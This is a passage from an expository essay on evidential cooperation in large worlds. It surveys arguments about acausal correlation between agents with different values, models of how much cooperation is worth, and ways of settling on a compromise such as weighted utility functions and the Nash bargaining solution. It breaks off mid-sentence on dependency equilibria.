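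Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* relies on something close to the first repair. They find it plausible that decision-making processes fall into several clusters and that an agent influences only her own. But they suggest that the values within that cluster might be roughly representative of a larger group, such as all civilisations that arose by evolution. Buhler holds the opposite view but admits that it relies on intuition.

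Alice doesn't need very accurate knowledge of these values if the gains from trade are large enough. Buhler warns that she is much more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain by helping strangers. But in the earlier example of a billion cooperators, it was enough for 1 attempt in 100 to serve values that some of them held. That example assumed her choice was equally good evidence about every cooperator, an assumption now in dispute.

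Buhler also allows that Alice might gain a lot even if very few of her correlated agents had different values, provided the total number of correlated agents was enormous. This concedes too much, because her like-minded correlated agents tend to make the same sacrifice, and the losses from this grow with the population just as fast as the gains. A larger universe with the same proportions would therefore not turn a net loss into a net gain.

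### DiGiovanni's argument from shared values

In the essay dated December 2025, DiGiovanni outlines his own model of decision-making, on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This is the comparison that matters most for trade. He intends his scepticism about ECL to apply at least to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. Buhler cites an earlier version of the argument, from 2023 and 2024. In a note linking to the essay, DiGiovanni said that it "basically holds up", though he thought other subjects were more important.

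In the earlier example of equal numbers of reducers and art lovers, trading 1 unit for 100 stops being worthwhile for a reducer only when her choice is a hundred times as much evidence about other reducers as about art lovers. His phrase "much more correlated" could mean more or less than that, so whether she has anything to gain depends on the size of the difference.

Values could affect correlations even between agents with no common history, because they influence what an agent thinks about before she decides. When a suffering reducer considers promoting art, she pictures the misery she will leave unrelieved, and some other reducers probably do the same. An art lover who considers relieving suffering doesn't face that difficulty. If such thoughts often determine the decision, the reducer's choice will be much better evidence about other reducers' choices than about art lovers'. But if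 both sides decide almost entirely by following the general argument for ECL, their particular values will have little effect on the correlation.

Thinking about ECL could also weaken the correlation between an agent's decisions and those of agents she used to resemble. A reader commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* imagined an agent who knows she was similar to another, but who is now reasoning about ECL while the other isn't. Their past similarity may no longer be evidence of what the other will do. She needs grounds for believing that their decisions stay correlated once she takes the correlation into account, which the reader thought would require recursive reasoning much like that in acausal trade.

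One of the FAQ's authors agreed that ECL is partly recursive, since an agent often asks what others will conclude about agents like her. But the author said that ECL doesn't strictly require the other party to reason at all. In principle, an agent could do it with a rock if her picture of the world somehow made the rock more likely to fall when she chose one act over another. This gives her no grounds for expecting a correlation with any particular stranger. She can expect one only with agents who are going through a similar deliberation, and such people probably care about distant places already. This narrows the range of their values, though they could still include both suffering reducers and art lovers.

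### Correlations as estimates

In ECL, agents' decisions are correlated only in the estimates of someone who doesn't yet know what they will choose. In everyday statistics, by contrast, a correlation is a pattern in a set of observations. Oesterheld points out that if two agents were seen to make the same decision every time, their decisions would be uncorrelated in that record, because neither agent's decision would ever vary.

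A person's acausal influence depends partly on her own beliefs, some of which are very hard to test. Suppose a woman thinks a stranger is 60 per cent likely to cooperate if she does and 40 per cent likely if she doesn't. If she cooperates, no one can test the 40 per cent figure, because it applies only if she doesn't. If the stranger is beyond her causal reach, she can't test the 60 per cent figure either, because she never finds out what the stranger did.

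Two careful reasoners could agree about everything they can check and still disagree about how their choices are related. Suppose a suffering reducer believes that art lovers' choices are correlated with hers, while an equally well-informed art lover believes that suffering reducers choose independently of him. Then only she helps. If their beliefs are swapped, only he helps, and if both believe in independence, neither does. No later observation will show either of them that they were mistaken, even if both would have preferred everyone to help.

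There may still be pressure towards agreement. Agents have to predict many things they can check, including mathematical results and the behaviour of nearby agents, and the methods that do this well might be similar everywhere. Those methods might also produce similar estimates about distant choices, but that is a further assumption, because agents who are good at predicting what they can check could still disagree about what none of them can check.

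Buhler assumes for simplicity that whether two agents' decisions match is an objective fact. He recognises this is controversial but doubts it affects his conclusions. If correlations between decisions are estimates instead, his requirement that agents form beliefs in similar ways becomes more important, because two followers of EDT will cooperate only if both believe their decisions are correlated.

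Acausal influence need not be mutual. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice has acausal influence over Bob, Bob over Charlie, and Charlie over Alice. They think Alice should benefit Charlie, even though her choice is evidence about Bob's. The policy is to help whoever has influence over you. If Alice follows it, Bob is more likely to follow it too, and therefore to help Alice.

### Agents who face different options

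So far, every agent has had the same two options, to help or not to help. Real agents would face very different decisions. A suffering reducer here might be choosing how to spend a charity's budget, while an art lover elsewhere is deciding whether to ban a blood sport. It is hard to say which of the art lover's options, if any, matches the suffering reducer's choice.

Even with small sums of money, two agents may disagree about what it means not to cooperate. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, another agent has 1 dollar and three options:

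- Pay the dollar, so that you get 10 dollars.
- Keep the dollar and give you 1 dollar at no cost to itself.
- Keep the dollar and leave your payoff as it is.

You might think the other agent gives you the free dollar by default, while it thinks it leaves you alone by default. You would then disagree about how generous each of its options is, and so about which of your options corresponds to each. You also have to decide how much of your money to transfer, and no amount stands out as the cooperative one. Nguyen and Aldred mention an unpublished argument that such differences make ECL irrelevant. They think the differences reduce ECL's value but don't eliminate it.

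They reply that agents can make the same decision at a more abstract level. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* similarly counts thinking a certain thought or choosing by a certain method as actions. For instance, an agent might decide to be more inclined to help the values of others with whom she is plausibly correlated, or to avoid doing great harm to those values. It is much easier to see how an art lover could make such a decision than to find an art lover's equivalent of a charity budget.

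Nguyen and Aldred propose a particular abstract decision, which is to commit from now on to doing one's best for the combined values of the agents with whom one practises ECL. They are optimistic about three things:

- This commitment is a natural one, so many different agents will think of it.
- Agents are able to make commitments of this kind.
- When agents decide whether to make it, their situations are reasonably similar.

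If all three are true, it doesn't matter that the charity worker and the art lover have different options. By making the commitment, each gains evidence that the other makes it, and each then looks for opportunities where they are.

### Whether the commitment can do the work

A critic commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* called this a "huge crux" for how common ECL is and how much it matters to us, and was puzzled that ECL's supporters had not emphasised it more. The critic found the claim somewhat plausible and counted it in favour of ECL, but was not convinced.

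The critic's first concern is that sincerely intending to do something doesn't make a person do it later. Suppose a woman resolves today to serve the combined values, and next year she gets a chance to do something much better for other people's values than for her own. If she decides then to help, this is evidence that agents who decide similarly in similar situations also help. But if she knows she isn't acting on a settled commitment, her helping is no evidence that she was committed a year earlier, or that strangers were.

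Someone who already practises updateless reasoning would have a reason to follow through, because she keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand. Most people would need another way to bind themselves. The critic considers cruder methods, such as spending time in communities with different values in the hope of absorbing them, but is wary of basing irreversible changes on such a complicated argument. An ideal agent could adopt new values on the condition that she return to her old ones if the argument turned out to be confused, but the critic, being human, can't.

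Unreliable commitments may do less damage than this suggests. Suppose that agents who commit later help on half of occasions, while those who don't commit help on a tenth. If a woman's commitment makes each stranger 1 percentage point more likely to commit, each stranger becomes 0.4 percentage points more likely to help on any given occasion. If everyone who committed always helped and nobody else ever did, the increase would be a full point. But her own expected sacrifice shrinks in the same proportion, because she also fails to follow through half the time and would sometimes have helped anyway. The exchange is therefore smaller but just as favourable, unless committing makes no difference to later behaviour or itself requires a sacrifice.

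The critic's other concern is harder to answer. As the woman works out how to bind herself, her decision becomes more specific to her. She has to choose which community to join, which habits to form or whom to make promises to, and a distant art lover faces no choices much like these. The cruder methods may also leave her far short of the full commitment that made the two decisions look alike.

Nguyen and Aldred are right only if agents with different values face much the same question about whether to commit, and their answers affect what they do later. The critic is right if agents decide case by case, or if a commitment strong enough to change their behaviour has to depend on circumstances that few strangers share. That last problem is less serious for Finnveden's more modest decisions. Someone can resolve not to do great harm to other agents' values for a small gain without considering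 many personal details, so many strangers could make the same resolution. But they would be committing to much less than if they resolved to do their best for everyone's values, and each can expect correspondingly less in return.

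## Calculating what cooperation is worth

Someone who thinks that agents with other values make decisions somewhat like she does still has to work out how much to give up for them. Their values might deserve none of her effort, or as much as her own values do. Simple models can't settle this because nobody knows the right inputs, but they help identify which inputs matter.

### When every decision matches

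Oesterheld begins with a deliberately unrealistic case. There are *n* agents whose decisions match perfectly, so either all of them help others or none does. Their values are unrelated, which means that a benefit to one agent is neither good nor bad for the rest. Each agent has two options:

- produce *b*ᵤ units of value for herself
- produce *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units for each of *k* agents whom she picks at random from the group

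If she serves herself, so does everyone else, and she gets *b*ᵤ. If she helps, everyone helps. Each of the *n* agents then has a chance of *k*/*n* of picking her, so she can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units. The *n* cancels out, and helping is better whenever

*k* × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ > *b*ᵤ

If an agent can help only one stranger at a time, she should do so whenever she can produce even slightly more for the stranger's values than for her own. Oesterheld concludes that in this case her own values have no priority over those of the other cooperators.

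He expects many weak correlations to have much the same implications as a few perfect ones. Whether they do depends on how many of the correlated agents share her values. Suppose her acausal influence on each of the others is 1 percentage point, and she helps one stranger at a time. If nobody else has her values, she can expect only a hundredth as much help as before, but she gives up just as much by helping. She should then help only if *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is more than 100 times *b*ᵤ.

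Suppose a million of the correlated agents share her values. If she helps, about 10,000 more of them do too, so their values lose about 10,000 × *b*ᵤ and gain about 10,000 × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ. She should again help whenever *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is even slightly larger than *b*ᵤ. Her weak influence doesn't change this because it is equally weak on everyone, so it reduces the gains and losses alike.

### When values overlap and influence is uneven

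In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden allows influence to vary and values to overlap. He supposes that a person can either benefit her own universe-wide values by *x* units or benefit the values of a random distant civilisation by 1 unit, and asks how small *x* must be before she should prefer the second option.

For each civilisation *i*, *v*(*i*) is its value overlap with her, and *c*(*i*) is her acausal influence on it. He then defines three averages over all *N* civilisations:

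- *f* is the average value overlap, Σ*v*(*i*) / *N*.
- *a* is her average influence when each civilisation counts in proportion to its overlap with her, Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ*v*(*i*).
- *b* is her average influence when each counts in proportion to its lack of overlap, Σ*c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ(1 − *v*(*i*)).

If every civilisation shares her values either completely or not at all, *a* is her average influence on those that share them, and *b* is her average influence on the rest.

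Without ECL, 1 unit for a random civilisation is worth *f* to her, so she should help it if *x* is less than *f*. With ECL, she must also count what her choice indicates about everyone else:

1. If she serves her own values, each civilisation is more likely by *c*(*i*) to serve its own. She values that at *x* × *v*(*i*), so the total is *x* × Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).
2. If she helps a random civilisation, each of the others is more likely by *c*(*i*) to do the same. She values each such act at *f*, so the total is *f* × Σ*c*(*i*).
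3. The two options are equally good when *x* = *f* × Σ*c*(*i*) / Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).
4. By the definitions above, Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) = *N* × *fa*, and Σ*c*(*i*) = *N* × (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).
5. Putting these into step 3, *N* cancels, and *x* = *f* + (1 − *f*)(*b*/*a*).

A benefit to a random civilisation is therefore worth *f* without ECL and *f* + (1 − *f*)(*b*/*a*) with it, so ECL multiplies the benefit's value by 1 + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*)/*f*. This calculation leaves out the direct effect of her own act, which is negligible if *N* is large.

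If she has no influence on civilisations with other values, *b*/*a* is 0 and ECL changes nothing. If she influences all civilisations equally, *b*/*a* is 1, and a benefit to a random civilisation is worth as much as a benefit to her own values, as in Oesterheld's case. In between, ECL moves the worth of a benefit to a random civilisation a fraction *b*/*a* of the way from *f* to 1. The table gives this worth, with the factor by which ECL raises it in brackets.

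| Average overlap *f* | *b*/*a* = 0 | *b*/*a* = 0.01 | *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 (1) | 0.02 (2) | 0.34 (34) | 1 (100) |
| 0.18 | 0.18 (1) | 0.19 (1.05) | 0.45 (2.5) | 1 (5.6) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (1) | 0.505 (1.01) | 0.67 (1.3) | 1 (2) |

The middle row uses Finnveden's own guess for *f*. He thinks there is a one in three chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of utilitarianism about pleasure, and that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise his values will be complex, and he would care about benefits to distant civilisations a tenth as much as benefits to his own values. Weighting each case by its probability gives 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and guesses one third. With these numbers, ECL raises the value of helping a random civilisation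 from 0.18 to about 0.45, a factor of about 2.5.

As he acknowledges, it isn't obvious that someone unsure of her values should average them like this. Taken separately, the simple values give a rise from 0.33 to 0.56 (a factor of 1.7), and the complex values give a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 (a factor of 4). ECL makes more difference to someone with rare values, because without it she has less reason to help strangers.

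Finnveden calls his numbers terrible and suspects that with much more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10. As long as *b* is no larger than *a*, the factor can't exceed 1/*f*, which is 5.6 when *f* is 0.18. To reach 10, *f* would have to be 0.1 or less. Finnveden says elsewhere that the range depends importantly on his intuition that people would care a bit about alien values even without ECL. The factor could also fall below 1.5 if DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. In that case, *b*/*a* could be 0.01, and ECL would add only 5 per cent.

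If a person thinks *b*/*a* is equally likely to be 0 or 1/3, and *a* is the same in both cases, she should use the average, 1/6, and value a benefit to a random civilisation at 0.32. Oesterheld recommends acting as if the universe is large because a person's choice matters far more in a large universe. That reasoning doesn't automatically support acting as if *b*/*a* is high, since her choice need not matter more in that case. A reader commenting on Finnveden's essay made a similar point about a published wager for acting as if correlations are high. The wager favours correlating with agents who aren't exact copies, but such agents may still share one's values.

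The model also assumes that other civilisations face a counterpart of her choice, with a similar *x*. Finnveden finds this a bit shaky but acceptable for a first attempt, partly because her influence on civilisations without such a choice is zero, so they drop out of the factor.

### Where the gains come from

Cooperation requires opportunities to do more for others than for oneself. *Diminishing returns* are a common source of these opportunities, and they are why the paperclip queen and the staple king could both gain by splitting their steel. Each agent gives up the least productive work for her own values and, in return, can expect someone elsewhere to do the most productive work for those values.

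Treutlein's model makes it possible to calculate how large these gains are. He sorts agents into types, where a type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. He assumes additive values and a finite number of agents who all follow EDT. They also start from the same probabilities for the types, before each learns her own, and each can commit once and for all to a compromise. If there are very many agents, the compromise benefits type *t* when

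Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *G*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × *L*

with the sum running over all the other types *t*′. Here *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* gives to any other agent being of type *t*′. *G*(*t*′) is what *t*'s values gain when an agent of type *t*′ switches to the compromise, and *L* is what they lose when an agent of type *t* switches.

A suffering reducer must weigh the art lovers' help (the left side of the condition) by how common she thinks art lovers are, and the loss from compromise (the right side) by how common she thinks fellow reducers are. If she is certain that everyone shares her values, the left side is zero and she has nothing to gain. Treutlein also shows that the same probabilities can include her doubts about whether others decide as she does. If she thinks art lovers are half as likely as fellow reducers to decide as she does, the condition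 changes as it would if there were half as many art lovers.

Suppose there are only two types, in mirror-image positions, and let *q* be the share of agents that each believes to be of the other type. If the types are equally common but a reducer's choice is three times as much evidence about other reducers as about art lovers, then *q* is effectively a quarter. Every agent has 1 unit of resources and spends a share *s* of it on the other type. The value produced is the square root of the resources spent, so a reducer can expect an average agent to produce

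(1 − *q*)√(1 − *s*) + *q*√*s*

for her values. The first term comes from her own type and the second from art lovers. Raising *s* lowers the first term and increases the second, and the total is highest when the two effects balance, at (1 − *q*)/√(1 − *s*) = *q*/√*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

At that share the total is √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), compared with 1 − *q* if everyone serves only their own values.

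| Share of the other type, *q* | Best share to spend on the other type | Lost through her own type | Gained from the other type | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 29.3% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The last three columns are percentages of what a reducer could expect without cooperation. When *q* falls from a half to a tenth, the net gain falls by a factor of nearly 70. Stuart Armstrong had already found this pattern in acausal trade and called it a "double decrease". When there are fewer agents of the other type, they give less help in total, and each of them also gives less because both sides have less reason to give. For small *q*, the net gain is close to *q*²/2, so halving *q* cuts it to about a quarter.

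With diminishing returns, a low *b*/*a* reduces the total gain from cooperation more than Finnveden's formula alone suggests. In his formula, the extra value of a single unit of help to strangers falls in proportion to *b*/*a*. A lower *b*/*a* also reduces the number of units worth giving, so the total gain falls much faster.

The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The best share to spend on the other type is then *q*. Suppose each agent has a billion units of resources and *q* is a tenth. An agent who spends 10 per cent on the other type loses only about 0.5 per cent of the value she could have produced for her own type, but gives the other type about 89 per cent of what it would get if she spent everything on it.

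| Share of the other type, *q* | Net gain, square-root returns | Net gain, logarithmic returns, 100 units | Net gain, logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

With a billion units, helping requires so little sacrifice that agents provide help of nearly the same value when *q* falls. The remaining loss comes mostly from having fewer partners. Treutlein connects this to Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", a situation in which securing some compromise matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it.

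If returns don't diminish, and a unit of resources produces as much value for one type as for the other, there is nothing to gain from swapping whenever *q* is below a half. This case may be common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that very rich people of the future will spend mostly on things whose value to them doesn't diminish as they get more. Two such people can still look for ways of using resources that suit them both, but at best this doubles what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once.

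In Forethought's alternative, everyone produces something they all value a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Each values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the civilisations and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If they all choose civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, a thousandfold gain. In Oesterheld's inequality, *k* is a million and *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is a thousandth of *b*ᵤ.

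In this example people can make agreements, but the arithmetic is similar under ECL. Only an agent's copies match a dollar she spends on simulations, while every correlated agent who values the shared good matches a dollar she spends on it. Forethought suggests that moving a dollar to the shared good could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars' worth of it across the universe. Its researchers disagree about the size of the multiplier because they disagree about how closely an agent's values correlate with her way of making decisions. The gain also depends on people giving more when each dollar does more good. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes however much good it does, so they would not give more.

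### The inputs that decide the answer

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) uses a small numerical model to test which inputs matter. The model has a million agents. Ten thousand, including you, share the same values, and you are indifferent to what the others want. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

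If you act only on your own values, those values gain about 21 dollars, one from you and 20 from agents who share them. If you cooperate, your values gain about 30 dollars, nearly all of it from agents with other values. The first row below is Nguyen and Aldred's result, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Change to the model | Gain from serving your own values | Gain from cooperating |
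|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $30 |
| Ten times as many agents in each group | $201 | $303 |
| Half as much influence on everyone | $11 | $15 |
| Half as much influence on agents with other values only | $21 | $15 |
| Cooperating produces 2 dollars instead of 3 | $21 | $20 |

The decision here can change if you have less influence on agents with other values relative to those who share yours, or if cooperating produces less. It doesn't depend on the number of agents or the overall strength of influence, provided the population is large enough that your own dollar makes little difference. Finnveden's formula gives the same result. With *f* at 0.01 and *b*/*a* at 0.5, a dollar for a random agent is worth about 50.5 cents to you, so 3 dollars are worth about 1.52 dollars, more than the 1 dollar you give up.

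It is uncertain whether a larger share of agents with your values favours cooperating. In this model it does, and if everyone shared your values, you would choose the 3 dollars even without ECL. But Nguyen and Aldred point out that a cooperator can probably create more value when the agents she serves want different things. In some models, this effect is strong enough that a larger share counts against cooperating.

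Agents with other values must also expect to gain from cooperating, so calculating one side's gain isn't enough. Finnveden imagines two equally large groups of agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The paperclip makers can produce 6 staples for each paperclip they forgo, while the staple makers can produce only 1 paperclip for each staple they forgo. Each agent has 20 percentage points of influence on every agent with the same values and 10 on every agent with the other values.

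Suppose that for each paperclip a paperclip maker forgoes, a staple maker forgoes *m* staples. The paperclip makers gain if 0.1 × *m* is more than 0.2, so *m* must be above 2. The staple makers gain if 0.1 × 6 is more than 0.2 × *m*, so *m* must be below 3. Any rate between 2 and 3 leaves both sides better off. If there were only one agent of each kind, each would bear the full cost of her sacrifice instead of 20 per cent of it. The paperclip maker would then need *m* above 10 and the staple maker would need it below 0.6, so no rate would suit both.

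Finnveden derives a general test from this. Each side's score is its influence on the other side divided by its influence on its own side, multiplied by its *leverage*, which is how much it gives the other side for each unit it forgoes. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a mutually beneficial exchange exists whenever the product of the two scores is greater than 1. In the example, the scores are 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the product is 1.5. The number of agents on each side doesn't affect the test, because the rate of exchange can make up for any imbalance.

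He expects agents will nearly always have more influence on their own side, so cooperation needs leverage to make up the difference. If agents on both sides have three times as much influence on their own side as on the other, each needs a leverage of more than 3 in a symmetrical exchange. A person with no good estimate of *b*/*a* can therefore be much more confident about helping strangers when she gives up almost nothing than when she gives up nearly as much as they gain.

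## Settling on a compromise without negotiating

The paperclip and staple makers could both gain at any exchange rate between 2 and 3, but they prefer different rates and can't talk. Every cooperator has the same problem on a larger scale. She has to guess a deal that strangers with other values will also guess, and then carry out her part.

Settling on a compromise is easy in the donation game because the players are in identical positions and can all do the same thing. Oesterheld removes the symmetry in a case he calls *superrational cake cutting*. Three players hold cakes in two flavours. Each may send any part of her cakes to the others, but only once and without talking. The players know one another's tastes and holdings, and they make decisions in strongly correlated ways.

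| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla lover | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla |
| Strawberry lover | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla |
| Neutral player | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry |

Many redistributions would leave all three better off. Deal A below is Oesterheld's, and the other two are variations on it.

| | Vanilla lover | Strawberry lover | Neutral player |
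|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Deal A | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla: 5 | 1 strawberry: 4 | 2 vanilla: 2 |
| Deal B | 3 vanilla: 6 | 1 strawberry: 4 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla: 2 |
| Deal C | 3 vanilla: 6 | 1½ strawberry: 6 | ½ strawberry, 1 vanilla: 1.5 |

Deal B is at least as good as Deal A for everyone, but the strawberry lover prefers C to B and the neutral player prefers B to C. It is also unclear what each player's choice is evidence of. If the vanilla lover sends away her strawberry cake, she may expect some vanilla in return, but she has no obvious way to work out how much.

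### One function for everyone to maximise

Oesterheld's answer is that cooperators should all adopt the same *compromise utility function* and act on it. He imposes one condition. If every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise function must rank it at least as high. According to a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, any function that meets this condition is equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' own utility functions:

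*U* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights λ. It even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values. Oesterheld argues that everyone should use the same impartial weights, though he had no general proof that biased weights miss possible gains. Suppose two agents each count their own values double. Neither will give up 1 unit to create 1.5 for the other, yet both would be half a unit better off if both did. Treutlein later proved that if values are additive and the trade-offs between them are smooth, agents who use different weights always miss some possible gains.

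Additive values have another advantage. When every *u* is a sum of contributions from separate regions, the compromise function splits up by region too, and agent *j*'s part of it is

λ₁*u*₁,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + λ₂*u*₂,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ)

The only act in this expression is her own, *a*ⱼ, so she can maximize the expression without knowing what anyone else is doing. She still has to know the weights and what the others value.

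If some cooperators have values that aren't additive, this no longer works, even for cooperators with additive values, because the compromise function includes everyone's values. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a puzzle adapted from Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises a billion dollars to each person who replies, provided that exactly five do. Everyone can agree that five replies would be best and still not know who should send them. If they all reason alike, the best each can do is reply with probability 1/4, which gives a 20 per cent chance that anyone gets paid.

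If the letters were numbered 1 to 20, the recipients could do much better, because numbers 1 to 5 are an obvious choice. Game theorists call such an option a *Schelling point*. It stands out, so people who can't communicate can expect one another to choose it. Many Schelling points on Earth depend on convention, such as driving on the right. Distant civilisations share no conventions, so they would need a deal that stands out to anyone who thinks about the problem.

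### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but the resulting compromise depends on arbitrary units. If we write the strawberry lover's values for the cakes as 4 and 1, she gets all the strawberry cake, the vanilla lover gets all the vanilla, and the neutral player gets nothing. Writing her values as 400 and 100 would describe the same tastes, but she would then get all the cake.

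*Range normalisation* removes the arbitrary units by giving each agent's best possible outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do better without a deal. Suppose a millionaire with $1,000,000 and a beggar with $100 want different things, and they divide the total equally between her wishes and his. Her wishes get $500,050 instead of $1,000,000, so she has no reason to take part. The correlation between their decisions may not change this. If the beggar accepts the rule because it favours him, his choice is poor evidence that the millionaire, whom it harms, would accept it too.

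Another method, *variance normalisation*, rescales values so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, this gives everyone equal voting power. Treutlein replies with a counterexample in which one player can give up 1 unit of value to give the other player 3, but the other player can do nothing to benefit her. Their values happen to have the same variance, so the method counts their units equally. Under the method she should make the sacrifice, which leaves her 1 unit worse off than without a deal. The example is a little unfair, since no deal could have benefited them both, but the method has no check that everyone gains.

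Oesterheld himself proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain. This still requires comparing different agents' units, but a mistake in the comparison would do less harm because everyone would gain something. He leaves open what baseline to measure the gain against, and whether value systems with more holders or more resources should gain more.

Sometimes no choice of weights makes the compromise function pick out a split that gives everyone some cake. Suppose the vanilla lover and the strawberry lover each have a weight of 1. If the neutral player's weight is below 2, she gets no cake, and if it is above 2, she gets all the vanilla and the vanilla lover gets none. At exactly 2, every way of dividing the vanilla between her and the vanilla lover scores the same, so the function doesn't determine which division to choose.

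The right weights may also depend on when the agents choose them. In another of Oesterheld's cases, one agent values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow a machine will make cake in one flavour, and each agent will be able to send 1 cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other. They don't yet know the flavour. If each flavour is equally likely, their prospects are as follows:

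| Policy | Value to the agent who prefers the flavour | Value to the other agent | Average for each, judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Choose weights tomorrow, so that both gain | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Fix equal weights today | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Fixing the weights today is best for both, but tomorrow one of them will regret it. Oesterheld therefore recommends updateless reasoning, which would keep them to the earlier choice. In CLR's 2018 essay *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR abbreviates ECL's old name), Lukas Gloor doubts that this would work among people, because most already have a rough idea whether their values would gain or lose from such a commitment. Someone who commits because she expects to gain can't assume that the likely losers will commit too.

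### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein looks for a deal directly and lets the weights follow from it. Let *d*ᵢ be what agent *i* gets without a deal and *x*ᵢ what she gets with one. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the largest product of gains:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

One of his examples has a player with 10 units of resources and a player with 5. The first player's value is the total number of units spent on her goals. The second gets diminishing returns, with *y* units from either player worth √(2*y*) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, she gets 10 and he gets about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each spends about 1.85 units on his goals and the rest on hers, which gives her about 11.31 and him about 3.84.

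The same rule also picks out a deal for the cakes.

| | Vanilla lover's gain | Strawberry lover's gain | Neutral player's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deal B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deal C | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.83 | 3.67 | 0.92 | 6.2 |

The vanilla lover gets about 2.4 vanilla cakes, the strawberry lover gets about 1.7 strawberry cakes, and the neutral player gets the rest. The choice of units no longer affects the result, because multiplying the strawberry lover's values by 100 would make every product 100 times as large, and the same deal would still have the largest one.

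Even if the players agree on who ends up with what, they may not agree on who sends what to whom. Under Deal B, the strawberry lover gives away all her vanilla and should receive one strawberry cake, but it could come from either of the others. The vanilla lover might send her strawberry cake to the neutral player, expecting him to pass on his own, while he keeps both and the strawberry lover is left with nothing. Treutlein thinks such ambiguity is unlikely in practice, because it requires trade-offs that stay constant over a range and match exactly between agents. Where it does arise, one division may stand out because it is particularly simple.

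He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point for cooperators across the universe, because it follows from a short list of plausible requirements:

- Nobody does worse than without a deal.
- No other deal would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
- The choice of units makes no difference.
- Neither do the players' names.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

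It also emerges from a standard model in which two people take turns making offers, as the risk of talks breaking down at each step approaches zero.

The best-known rival to the Nash bargaining solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have gained. Treutlein objects to how it treats agents who share values, as many do in ECL. If two players with the same goals and a third with different goals divide a surplus of 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goals, while Nash's solution gives them two thirds. He also reports that searches for Nash's solution turn up more than ten times as many papers, though he admits that Nash is the more famous name. These search results are weak evidence about what aliens would find obvious. Treutlein describes the inference from one agent's search for plausible requirements to another's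 as a judgement of psychological plausibility.

### Beliefs that would support a deal

A deal is useful to an evidential reasoner only if she would expect to do worse by departing from it. Game theorists usually test for this by checking whether the deal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. In ECL with additive values, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to serve her own values, apart from ties between equally good acts. The test leaves out what a person's choice indicates about other people's choices.

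The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced *dependency equilibria* in 2003 to make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rational, as *Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts. For each player *i*, any act *a* that has a positive probability must satisfy

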